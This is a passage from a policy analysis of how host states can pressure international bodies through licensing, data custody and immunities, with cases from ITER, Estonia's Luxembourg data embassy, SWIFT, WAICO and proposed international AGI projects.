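- It had reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release, which could force changes to the ventilation and to other systems around the chamber.
- Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight, known defects and some extreme events, including a very severe earthquake. One of the defects was that the concrete base had come away from some of its earthquake bearings.
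- The first two chamber sections did not have the right dimensions, so ITER could not be sure that its welding method would work.

Several of these problems were connected. Higher radiation may require thicker shielding, which would add weight to the concrete slab, 120 metres long and 80 metres wide, that supports the reactor. The regulator had let ITER pour the part of the slab under the reactor in 2014, but had asked for proof that the equipment would not overload it. If ITER had welded the chamber before settling the final weight, it might later have found that it could not add the shielding it needed without overloading the slab.

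ASN's letter describes the shielding design only as unfinished, and ITER could carry on with preparatory work. ASN advised ITER to avoid work on the misshapen sections that would be hard to reverse, and to carry out a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, before applying again. Some press accounts made the decision sound harsher than it was. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear* reported that ASN had ordered a halt to assembly and had found the shielding inadequate.

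### What caused the delay

ITER played down the decision. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, called hold points a customary part of licensing and said this one had not affected the schedule so far. ITER hoped to answer the main questions by mid-year. In May 2022 it lowered the first complete module, a chamber section with its magnets and thermal shield, into the reactor pit.

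ITER itself then found a worse problem when it discovered that corrosion had started to crack some of the roughly 23 kilometres of cooling pipe on the thermal shield panels, as Nuclear News reported in December 2022 in *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays*. The organisation had planned to correct the shape of the first chamber section in the pit, but the pipes could not be repaired there. The director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said there was "no other solution but to remove it", according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. Cranes lifted the module back out in 2023.

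The regulator's refusal probably did not delay ITER much by itself, because the organisation would have had to stop work to deal with the pipes anyway. It may even have saved time. If ITER had received approval in February 2022 and quickly welded the first two sections, it could have had to cut them apart again to reach the pipes.

Under ITER's 2016 schedule, the reactor was to produce its first plasma in December 2025 and run on its full fuel, a mix of deuterium and tritium, in 2035. Under the 2024 schedule, research operation starts in 2034 and work with the full fuel in 2039. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine contributed along with the defects, so French regulation does not explain the whole delay.

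Assembly has since gone better. ITER began installing modules one after another in April 2025, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo, and lowered in the sixth of nine on 28 July 2026. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reported in October that the last should follow in mid-2027, about half a year early. ITER will then weld the sections together, the step at the centre of the regulator's 2013 hold point. Published accounts do not make clear whether the regulator has formally lifted it.

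The regulator merged with its technical institute in 2025 to become the ASNR. In April 2026 it also published a decision exempting ITER's vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment, as ITER had requested. According to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026), the pressure-equipment classification came from conventional reactors. Pressure is the main strain on the vessel in those reactors, but not in a fusion machine. French law was therefore a poor fit for ITER in some respects, and the regulator was willing to adjust it, though only after more than a decade of construction.

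### Two kinds of dependence

| | Fuel bank | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | IAEA | ITER Organization |
| Custody | Kazakh operator and Kazakh guards | ITER Organization, on a site the host side provides |
| Safety rules | Kazakh law, which must apply IAEA standards | French law |
| Safety regulator | Kazakh authorities, with a right of review for the IAEA | French regulator |
| Exit | Ship the cylinders through Russia or China | None for the machine, which stays in France |

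The IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank, but Kazakhstan has custody of it. ITER's staff run their own site and have custody of the reactor, but they need a French permit to proceed to the next step. Custody matters most when an organisation needs to remove something quickly, while the permit matters most during construction, when each month of delay costs money.

ITER would find it much harder to leave its host country than the IAEA fuel bank would. Uranium hexafluoride is a commodity, so the IAEA could move its stock or, with enough money, buy the same amount again and store it elsewhere. Nobody can move ITER's reactor, which stands on a purpose-built slab and has a chamber that will weigh about 5,200 tonnes. As the members' investment grows every year, their threat to go elsewhere becomes less believable.

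### Protection or veto

The argument for host regulation starts with the people of Provence and Oskemen, who would breathe whatever escaped in an accident. The organisations' immunity would make it hard for them to sue, but they can hold their own government to account. That government also pays for some of the damage. The Kazakh agreement makes Kazakhstan the state responsible for the installation under the treaty on nuclear liability, and requires it to cover claims against the IAEA that result from mistakes by Kazakh officials or the operator. It would be unreasonable to give a state that liability without letting it inspect the site.

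An organisation is also a poor judge of its own safety when it is behind schedule. ITER's managers wanted to begin assembly in early 2022 with two misshapen chamber sections and an unfinished shielding design. They may well have caught the problems themselves, but an outside regulator had no deadline to meet and could refuse permission more easily.

The opposing worry is that a licence gives the host a veto. An organisation can't build or operate without one, and even strong immunities don't help if it has promised to obey the licensing authority. A host that wanted a concession on another subject could keep asking for more earthquake studies. Outsiders would find this as hard to detect as deliberate delay over a visa, and harder to criticise, because few governments want to oppose a safety study.

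There is no public evidence that either Kazakhstan or France has abused its position. The public record on France supports the stronger conclusion that the 2022 refusal was ordinary safety regulation. The regulator applied a condition it had set in 2013, gave specific reasons in writing and told ITER how to apply again. ITER had itself reported some of the faults, and its later discoveries suggest that the caution was sensible. France also had no obvious motive to obstruct, since it had wanted the reactor and gains jobs and prestige from it.

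Less has happened in Kazakhstan. The host has received and stored the uranium, and specialists from Austrian and Bulgarian companies checked all 60 cylinders for leaks in 2023 and 2024. The IAEA found that the bank met its safety standards. This good record comes from years when Kazakhstan and the agency got on well. A request to send fuel to a country that Kazakhstan or its neighbours wanted to punish would be a harder test.

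The Kazakh agreement does more than ITER's to stop the host from using safety regulation as a pretext for pressure. Kazakhstan has to apply the IAEA's own standards, changing its laws if necessary, and the agency may send missions to check. If Kazakh inspectors demanded something unusual, the IAEA could compare the demand with a published standard and take the dispute to arbitrators. The agency is unusually well placed to write such a clause because it sets the world's nuclear safety standards. ITER had no comparable international rules for a fusion reactor of this size, so Article 14 of its agreement refers to French law, and French officials decide whether ITER has complied.

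## International data centres in Italy, Luxembourg and the United States

Like ITER's reactor, a data centre needs a purpose-built site, a lot of electricity and the host's cooperation. But its owner can copy the data and send the copy abroad, which nobody can do with a reactor or a cylinder of uranium. This helps an owner that needs only the records more than one that needs the machines. The European weather centre could not make its forecasts without its supercomputers in Bologna, whereas Estonia uses a data centre in Luxembourg mainly to back up government records. The payments company SWIFT kept copies of its messages in the United States and had no treaty to protect them.

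### How the weather centre chose Bologna

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organisation that forecasts the world's weather up to about two weeks ahead. Its headquarters are in Reading, England, where its supercomputers also used to be. Its Council, in which the member states vote, acknowledged in a resolution that Britain had provided rent-free accommodation for 40 years, but found that the site had no long-term room for a bigger data centre (ECMWF, 2017). ECMWF wanted ten times as much computing capacity, according to GÉANT, which runs Europe's research data network.

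The search for a new site began in May 2015, according to a timeline from Bologna's city government (Comune di Bologna, 2017). This was more than a year before the Brexit referendum, so the vote did not prompt the search. Britain suggested other sites in 2015, but the Council found them technically and financially inadequate and opened a competition. *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell'Accordo* (Senato della Repubblica, 2017), the Italian bill to ratify the eventual agreement, lists the competitors as Italy, Iceland, Finland, Luxembourg and Britain.

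A panel of experts and member-state representatives judged the bids on cost, technical quality, environmental impact and ability to deliver, according to *ECMWF’s new data centre* by Cineca, an Italian supercomputing consortium that had supported Bologna's bid. Cineca's short list of criteria does not mention the legal protection each host would offer. Legal protection mattered less than usual because all five competitors were members of ECMWF and its Protocol on Privileges and Immunities already bound them.

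The panel recommended Bologna. In March 2017 the Council unanimously told the director-general to negotiate with Italy, and kept a Finnish site at Kajaani as the only fallback. ECMWF therefore had a second offer while it negotiated, which few organisations have when they deal with a host. The Council approved the Italian terms on 22 June. It also decided that the data centre would have no more than 20 staff, who would only run the machines, and that the headquarters and its scientists would stay in Britain unless the Council made a separate decision to move the headquarters.

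### The building and its power supply

The region of Emilia-Romagna owns the building, a former tobacco factory, and lets ECMWF use it free of charge. The Italian state set aside €40 million to prepare the site between 2017 and 2019. It also agreed to pay ECMWF €4 million a year from 2019, and to give the region €250,000 a year for maintenance from 2020. ECMWF can claim adjoining land if it asks between July 2024 and June 2033. These generous terms leave ECMWF dependent on both a national and a regional government. A supplementary agreement between ECMWF, Italy and the region details their relations and records the region's consent to the use of its property.

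ECMWF buys the site's electricity under a commercial contract. In its *Tender Instructions* (2022), it invited companies to supply green energy from January 2023. The Italian government therefore does not supply the power, although it regulates the market and the grid.

*ECMWF's new data centre in Italy* (Dell'Acqua, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes how the site copes with a power failure. Two separate lines feed it, each able to carry the site's full design load of 10 megawatts. Five backup units each combine a spinning generator with a diesel engine, so the current doesn't drop while the engine starts. If one unit fails, the other four can carry the load. By 2025 the site had 13 megawatts available, according to ECMWF's *Annex 1 Specification of Requirements* (2025). These precautions would keep the computers running through a storm or a short cut-off, but the diesel engines need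 fuel deliveries, so the site could not keep running if the host were determined to shut it down.

The cooling system gives Italian regulators some power over the site as well. ECMWF planned to save money and energy by cooling with groundwater for part of the year. It needed a licence to start the wells, and the environmental authority limits how much water it may take. But the site also has chillers and outdoor coolers, so the computers could run without the wells, though the bills would be higher. The French regulator had far more power over ITER, which could not assemble its reactor without approval.

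### What Italy agreed to protect

ECMWF's Protocol exempts its property and income from direct taxes and gives it immunity from lawsuits and from enforcement against its assets. ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol* explains that no state should profit from the money other members pay, and that no member's laws should take precedence over the others'. Both reasons apply equally to countries that host a data centre and those that host the headquarters.

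ECMWF's *Amended Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2022) protects the organisation's headquarters more explicitly than its data centre in Bologna. The first article makes ECMWF's premises inviolable, but the rule that the director-general must consent to any entry applies to "the State in which the Headquarters of the Centre are located", which is Britain. Italian police would still be bound by the general rule of inviolability, but Italy could argue that the consent rule did not apply in Bologna.

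A separate agreement with Italy can close that gap. The agreement's second annex sets out the privileges and immunities that Italy guarantees to ECMWF and its staff in Bologna, in line with the Protocol. The main text divides liability, including liability to third parties, between ECMWF and the Italian government. If the two cannot settle a dispute, it goes to arbitration under ECMWF's founding convention.

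ECMWF also has offices in Bonn, where it runs its EU-funded work under a third hosting agreement. ECMWF's *Hosting Agreement Germany* (2024) promises electricity, water and online services on terms at least as good as those for the highest federal authorities in the city. If one of these services fails, ECMWF gets the same priority as those authorities. This matters even more for a supercomputer than for an office, because a missed forecast cannot be made up later.

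Italy has little reason to use the data centre to put pressure on ECMWF. Italy is a member, and its air force represents it there, so shutting down the computers would deprive the country of its own forecasts. It would also deprive the region of the main attraction of a technology campus on which it has spent heavily. ECMWF's members are all European states on fairly good terms with each other, and no dispute like those over Palestine or Iran has tested the arrangement.

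### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia runs much of its government through digital registers. If an attack or disaster destroyed its servers at home, it would need copies of the registers abroad to keep essential services going, according to Euronews (2019). It chose Luxembourg partly because Luxembourg has state-owned data centres built to keep working through unexpected faults, and Estonia had none of that standard, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. Luxembourg was also willing to grant immunity. Estonia's Information System Authority is responsible for the security of the systems there, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI).

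The two governments signed their treaty on 20 June 2017. Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the full text and an explanation. The explanation states that the site, which people call a data embassy, is not legally an embassy and that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it.

The treaty's preamble calls the Vienna Convention "not sufficient" for hosting data and information systems. The Convention protects buildings that a diplomatic mission uses for its work, along with the mission's own archives. No diplomats work in the Estonian server room, and government records such as the land register are not a mission's archives. Estonia might have persuaded a court that the Convention covered the room and its data, but it would not want to rely on that argument if the room held its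 last copy of the population register. The treaty avoids the problem by defining everything Estonia stores in the room as Estonian archives, which such treaties usually protect more strongly than any other records.

The agreement gives Estonia strong rights over a room in Luxembourg, much like the UN's rights over its site in Manhattan. Luxembourg rents Estonia the room, and international and EU law govern the treaty, with Luxembourg's law filling the gaps. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, overstated Estonia's rights when he told Euronews that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

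### Entry, seizure, connections and termination

No Luxembourg official may enter the room without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or another dangerous emergency that calls for immediate action. The treaty does not require Luxembourg to report such an entry to Estonia, whereas Kazakhstan must make sure that the IAEA learns of every entry to the fuel bank. Luxembourg must guard the room to the same standard as its own property.

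The room and the data are exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution, so a creditor who won a judgment against Estonia could not have the servers seized. Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune from every form of legal process. These immunities bind Luxembourg's courts and officials, but a foreign software company could still cancel a licence, as American suppliers could cancel the ICC's. The treaty has no general exception for national security, unlike Britain's agreement with the European Forest Institute.

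Data in Luxembourg are of little use to Estonia if it cannot access them. The treaty forbids censorship or "any restriction of any kind" on the room's communications, and Estonia may encrypt them. If events beyond anyone's control interrupt the connection, the site gets the same priority as diplomatic missions. The treaty has no separate clause on electricity, but Luxembourg must provide the room in full working condition. The treaty cannot bind the neighbouring countries, whose networks carry the data between landlocked Luxembourg and Estonia.

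The treaty gives no immunities to individuals. The site does not need resident staff, and Estonian technicians can travel to Luxembourg freely as EU citizens, so visas give this host almost no leverage.

Estonia or Luxembourg can end the treaty on 24 months' notice without giving a reason. Luxembourg may then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that representative, Luxembourg must protect the data and equipment like its own archives and release them only to "a legal representative of the Republic of Estonia". The drafters seem to have had an occupation or the collapse of the government in mind. A rule like this might have helped in 1939, when the Bank for International Settlements obeyed an order that Czech central bankers had signed under German threats.

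The treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg does not explain how to recognise a legal representative. If a government in exile and a government in Tallinn both asked for the data, Luxembourg would have to choose between them, at least until arbitrators ruled. Luxembourg could not prevent the tribunal from forming, because the President of the International Court of Justice can appoint any arbitrators still missing after three months. But only the two states can bring a case, so the arbitrators might first have to decide who spoke for Estonia.

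Monaco followed Estonia with its own e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

### The SWIFT subpoenas

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, owned by financial institutions, that carries payment instructions between banks. It does not move the money, but its messages can show who paid whom and how much. It is a company and does not have the immunities of an international organisation. In 2001 it had one operating centre in the Netherlands and another in Virginia. Each stored all the messages for 124 days so that either could take over if the other failed.

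After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, began to serve subpoenas on the American centre to trace payments to terrorists. These were administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without first asking a judge. Because the centre, in Virginia, held a copy of all the data, the subpoenas could cover records of a payment from a bank in Madrid to one in Milan that had nothing to do with the United States.

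SWIFT complied but negotiated limits. The Treasury agreed to search the data only for terrorism investigations, and SWIFT's representatives could monitor the searches and object to them. The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. Later that year, Belgian and European data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken European privacy law by complying.

In 2007 SWIFT decided to build another operating centre, in Switzerland, and from the beginning of 2010 it used only its Dutch and Swiss centres to store messages between European banks. A subpoena served in Virginia no longer produced those messages, so the United States had to negotiate with the EU. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in February 2010, and a second took effect that August. It let the United States keep much of its access, but Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that each American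 request meets the agreed conditions before SWIFT hands over data.

If SWIFT had had the UN's protection under the General Convention, it could have refused the first subpoena. Its immunity from legal process would have covered the subpoena, and its files would have been inviolable in Virginia as well as in the Netherlands. The Treasury would have had to ask for the data, and forcing SWIFT to hand it over after a refusal would have broken a treaty. SWIFT might well have agreed anyway in the autumn of 2001, when most governments wanted to help. But its member states would have had a stronger claim to be consulted, and they could have set conditions at the start instead of nine years later.

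Moving the data worked because the Treasury's power over it depended largely on where the copy was. The move did less to reduce SWIFT's dependence on American customers and access to the American market. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks as US sanctions on Iran returned, although the EU opposed those sanctions. Treaty immunity might not have prevented the suspensions either, since the ICC's immunities did not stop the United States from sanctioning the court's judges and prosecutors.

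### A framework for digital embassies

The World Economic Forum, the foundation that organises the annual meeting in Davos, wants to make arrangements like Estonia's easier to copy. At a session there on 20 January 2026, Cathy Li, who heads its AI centre, described a planned framework for "digital embassies". Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026), an automated record of the session, reports that the Forum would launch a draft in Jeddah in April and consult on it for 12 months. On that timetable, the consultation would run until the spring of 2027.

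The plan covers many of the same subjects as the Estonian treaty, including access rights, jurisdiction, dispute settlement and permission to use encryption. It adds portability, meaning that a state should be able to move its data and computing work to another host. This would be useful because a host has less leverage over a state that can leave quickly.

Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary for foreign affairs, compared the framework to a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies". He wanted to spare each pair of governments from working out the same clauses again. The comparison is somewhat generous, because nearly every state has joined the Vienna Convention, which binds its parties, whereas the Forum cannot make international law. Fasel said governments would use the framework as a guide for their own bilateral agreements, and a host could leave out any clause it disliked.

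A real convention would do more, because a host that seized one state's servers would break a promise to all the other parties, just as Switzerland would break a promise to several governments if it seized the assets of the Bank for International Settlements. But a convention would probably take years to negotiate, because states disagree about how much access police should have to data abroad, and some of the likely parties would be hosts while others would be customers.

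Switzerland hopes to be a host, and Fasel expects governments to compete for this business. He pointed to Swiss neutrality, stability and science, and offered access to a supercomputer in Lugano and to Apertus, a Swiss AI model whose developers have published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued for such sites because some countries lack the water and electricity for large data centres, and putting a data centre in another country is easier than moving a power grid.

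A country that runs its AI systems abroad because it lacks electricity would depend on its host more than Estonia depends on Luxembourg. Estonia keeps its main systems at home and needs Luxembourg only if they fail, whereas such a country would have nothing to fall back on if the host cut it off. When a Swiss official asked how the framework would treat different kinds of government data, Li suggested keeping training data and model training at home while other countries handle inference, which means running the finished model. This would keep the training data out of the host's reach, but the host's data centre would still process officials' questions to the model, which can also be sensitive.

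### Encryption and copies elsewhere

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. If Estonia encrypts its copies and keeps the keys outside Luxembourg, anyone who takes the servers will be unable to read the data. This protection does not depend on the host's good faith, and it also works against thieves and foreign intelligence services, which are not parties to any treaty with Estonia.

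The owner still has to decide where to keep the keys. Estonia's copies are meant for use after a disaster at home, so keys stored only in Tallinn could be lost along with the main servers. Keys held by staff at the site are also unsafe, because the authorities can pressure them. When the Houthis took computers and servers from the UN compound in Sanaa, they were also holding 20 employees there for questioning. An organisation could give its local staff no keys, or divide a key among officials in several countries.

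Encryption protects data in storage better than data in use. An ordinary computer must decrypt data before processing it, so a skilled person who controls the building could try to read it from a running machine. Some newer chips also encrypt the working memory, but the data's owner then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. It is therefore easier to keep data from the host when a data embassy only stores copies than when it runs government services.

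Encryption also does not stop a host from wiping a disk or cutting the power, so the owner needs another copy elsewhere. If Luxembourg destroyed everything in the Estonian room, Estonia would lose a backup but none of its records, provided its systems at home were working. Luxembourg would gain very little and would damage its reputation with every other customer. The copies must be recent, because a register restored from last month's backup would lack a month of births and house sales.

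But each copy also creates another place where someone can seize or demand the data. SWIFT stored its messages twice to guard against a technical failure, and the American subpoenas reached the second copy. If the Virginia centre had held encrypted messages and no keys, the Treasury could not have read what it got there. It might then have ordered SWIFT to fetch the keys from Europe, and SWIFT would have found that hard to refuse because it does business in the United States. An organisation with treaty immunity has a legal right to refuse such an order.

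Neither measure would help ECMWF much, because its weather data are not very secret and a copy of them cannot produce tomorrow's forecast. To be safe from a shutdown in Bologna, it would need a second supercomputer in another country or a promise of time on someone else's. A full duplicate might nearly double the cost. A long notice period also protects records better than machines. Two years is ample time to copy Estonia's registers to a new host, but preparing a supercomputer site can take longer. In Bologna, the builders started in December 2018, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that ECMWF took over only part of the site in June 2021, 30 months later.

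## Where existing and proposed AI bodies would sit

The international AI bodies that exist today work in offices and meeting rooms. Some proposed ones would also own data centres and train their own models. Their host countries would then control machines that the organisations could not easily replace, and model weights that the hosts might want for themselves.

### A seat in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is not part of the UN, so the General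 Convention does not protect it.

Eight more countries, including Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026). The standing committee of China's parliament approved the treaty on 6 November, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that month that the treaty had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify it, Yicai (2026) reported. Russia's government accepted the treaty later in November, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026).

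The treaty needs only three ratifications to take effect. The Russian business site Klerk (2026) gives 26 November as the starting date, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so it may have confused the two.

According to a commentary on the treaty by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, WAICO may work only on civilian AI. Its tasks include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. WAICO can do all this without owning chips or training models, so for now China will mainly host a secretariat.

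At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian foreign ministry official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If WAICO provided that access through data centres in China, a member that fell out with the Chinese government could lose it as well as its place at a meeting.

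### What China has promised

According to Klerk, Russia's foreign ministry has published the text of the WAICO treaty. Magliveras does not mention a clause on immunities, but he skips several articles, so the treaty may contain one. China does not appear to have published a headquarters agreement with WAICO.

China has headquarters agreements with two development banks, the New Development Bank (2022) in Shanghai and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing. Each agreement refers to the bank's existing founding treaty, so China's detailed promises as host came after the treaty. The Shanghai agreement covers the bank's "status, immunities, privileges and facilities" and starts from the principle that the bank should be able to function effectively. China could reuse much of this for WAICO.

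A bank mainly needs protection for its money and records, whereas WAICO will depend more on open communications. These matter more in Shanghai than in most host cities because China filters internet traffic and regulates encryption. Promising WAICO the unrestricted, encrypted communications that Luxembourg promised Estonia would therefore be a much bigger concession for China than it was for Luxembourg.

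The treaty's voting rules, as Magliveras describes them, do not give China a veto as host. WAICO's decision-making body, the Council, needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Once all 38 signatories have ratified, 26 members would be a quorum, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision China opposed.

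The early period is riskier because WAICO can start work with three members, two of which would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision, though only if the other member present abstained. China and two close partners could adopt the rules of procedure, and presumably approve a headquarters agreement, before most signatories had a vote. A signatory that cares about the terms of the seat therefore has good reason to ratify quickly.

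China's money could give it more influence than its vote does. The Council will set members' yearly dues using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for cross-border post. WAICO may also accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means non-member governments. If he is wrong, a wealthy host could pay far more than its dues and so become hard to contradict.

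For some WAICO members, Shanghai is clearly a better location than New York. Russia, Iran and Sudan have all signed the WAICO treaty, and all three complained in 2026 that the United States had kept their leaders or officials away from UN meetings. But China is also a powerful host, and nobody yet knows whether it would admit a delegate from a government with which it was in dispute. This may not be tested soon, because Magliveras expects the organisation to appeal mainly to Asian and African states, not to the Western governments most likely to clash with China.

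### The UN's AI centre in The Hague

The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute runs a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague. A Host State Agreement between the UN and the Netherlands, published on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl, covers the centre. The General Convention, which the Netherlands joined in 1948, also protects it.

The agreement defines the centre's property as all property, "be it material, real, or intellectual", so the Dutch authorities would find it hard to argue that software is unprotected because it is not physical. The General Convention of 1946 has no such wording. The definition also covers property that the centre only holds or administers, which is useful for a research body that may work on models or data that belong to others. The agreement's definitions do not mention model weights, and lawyers could still argue over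 whether these count as intellectual property.

The definition covers only property in the Netherlands, so it would not cover a file on a rented server in Ireland. But the definition applies "without prejudice to the General Convention", which protects UN property wherever it is. The centre could rely on the Convention to protect the Irish file if Ireland were bound by it.

The centre's premises include parts of buildings, installations and facilities that it uses "in consultation with the host State", which could easily include a server room. This wording is more favourable to the organisation than that of the UK's agreement with the European Forest Institute, because it mentions only consulting the host, not getting its consent.

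The centre is also better protected against the United States than the ICC is in the same city. The United States has joined the General Convention, so it would break that treaty if it froze the centre's money in an American bank. An AI body that wants protection from states other than its host would gain a lot from being part of the UN, but it would also have to accept the UN's politics and procedures.

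### MacAskill's plan for an AI project modelled on Intelsat

WAICO and the Hague centre have little that a host would want to seize. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a body that would have much more. It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

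His model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would fund the project, own shares in it and stop training the most advanced models outside it. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models.

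Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. MacAskill proposes this split partly to make the project more attractive to the American government, without which he thinks it could not happen. His other reason is that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, and the supply is easier to expand.

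That would leave the United States in a position to take over. MacAskill gives the example of the American government seizing full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. He proposes two technical safeguards against this:

- The data centres would have kill switches, to which the leaders of all the founding members would have access.
- The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed.

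With nine founding members, six would have to agree to decrypt the weights. The United States would need the support of five others, and any four members could block decryption. Six of the other eight could also decrypt the weights without American consent, which the United States might find harder to accept than the kill switches.

The plan does not specify whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one leader could, New Zealand could shut down data centres in Texas, and each of the nine members could threaten to stop the project whenever it lost an argument. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block any attempt to use the switch against it. A threshold like the one for the weights would avoid both problems.

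A headquarters agreement depends on the host honouring it. MacAskill allows for the possibility that the host will break it, and proposes switches and split weights meant to make a seizure useless. Whether these would work is a separate technical question.

### What the draft treaty leaves out

MacAskill adds a plain-English draft of the founding treaty. He says it spells out his proposal in more detail, but it is much weaker than the proposal on the host's power.

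| | Proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the United States | 50% | 50% |
| Other compute | Spread across founding members | In "a Founding Member country or countries" |
| Kill switches | Leaders of all founding members have access | No clause |
| Model weights | Encrypted and split; two-thirds of founders must agree to decrypt | Owned by the project; no clause on encryption or splitting |
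| Major decisions | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Two-thirds of votes |
| Headquarters and immunities | No terms | No clause |

The treaty's clause on location puts half the compute on American territory and the other half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Because the United States is itself a founding member, the clause, read literally, would allow the project to put every data centre there. MacAskill clearly did not intend this, and adding the word "other" would fix it.

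The voting rules matter more, because votes follow shares and the United States would own 52 per cent. The other founders would own 15 per cent between them, 10 per cent would go to countries that obey the project's rules on training, and outside investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Most decisions fall under the 50 per cent rule, so the United States could take them alone. Choosing the company to develop the AI is a major decision, but choosing sites and power suppliers is not listed as one. The United States, which would be the largest host, could therefore decide where the machines go.

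Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. Before outside investors buy any shares, the project will have issued 77 per cent of them. If only issued shares count, the American 52 per cent gives the United States 67.5 per cent of the votes, slightly more than two-thirds and enough to amend the treaty alone. The same would happen if companies bought all of the remaining 23 per cent, because companies do not get votes. MacAskill writes that the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so he probably meant to count the shares differently, but the draft does not explain how.

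In the main proposal, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree to any major decision. That would stop the United States from acting alone, regardless of how the shares were counted. The draft omits this condition, which is probably the most important thing to restore.

The draft also has no clause on the project's headquarters, inviolability or immunity from legal process, or on what the host must do in an emergency. It makes the project the owner of the models, but an owner without immunity depends on the host's courts and legislature to respect its property. Intelsat had better terms in its permanent treaty, signed in 1971, which put the headquarters in Washington and provided for a headquarters agreement with the United States. An AI project would also be more exposed to its hosts than Intelsat was, because all its data centres would stand on some state's land. Intelsat's satellites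 were in orbit, and the countries that used them generally owned their own ground stations.

MacAskill follows Intelsat in making the first treaty temporary. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of creating AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. This would let them correct mistakes, but by then the United States might already have half the machines and a working AGI, and so the least reason to make concessions. The smaller founders would do better to settle the hosting terms at the start.

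### Would the United States agree?

In 1988 the United States refused even to name an arbitrator in the dispute over the PLO mission, so letting foreign leaders switch off data centres on American soil would be a large step. MacAskill argues that the United States would gain a lot in return and still control most decisions. The other members would share the cost, their scientists would be more willing to take part, and the project would get advanced chips first.

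He also thinks the other countries could apply pressure. The chip-making countries could withhold the equipment needed to make advanced processors, or threaten to sell it to China. Others could close their markets to American AI products. These threats might also deter the United States from seizing the project later, but they would take effect slowly, because a ban on new equipment would not stop data centres that are already running.

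If American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, the savings from sharing costs matter more. If they expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly, they might accept much higher costs, and frightened allies might make threats that seem far-fetched today. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second situation but that the first situation is more probable, so the plan relies mostly on a change of opinion that he doesn't expect.

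### Laboratories outside the United States

The earlier *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, went further than MacAskill's proposal on exclusivity. It proposed a single international institution that alone could develop advanced AI, while its members enforced a ban on such work everywhere else. The institution would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and supported collectively by its members. None of these four features limits the host state's power over the laboratory. This omission is serious because a host that seized the world's only advanced AI laboratory would have no competitor.

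In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European-led laboratory modelled on CERN. CERN's site crosses the border between Switzerland and France, and it has agreements with both governments. Either government could stop the main accelerator by closing its part of the tunnel, so having two hosts does not halve the power of each.

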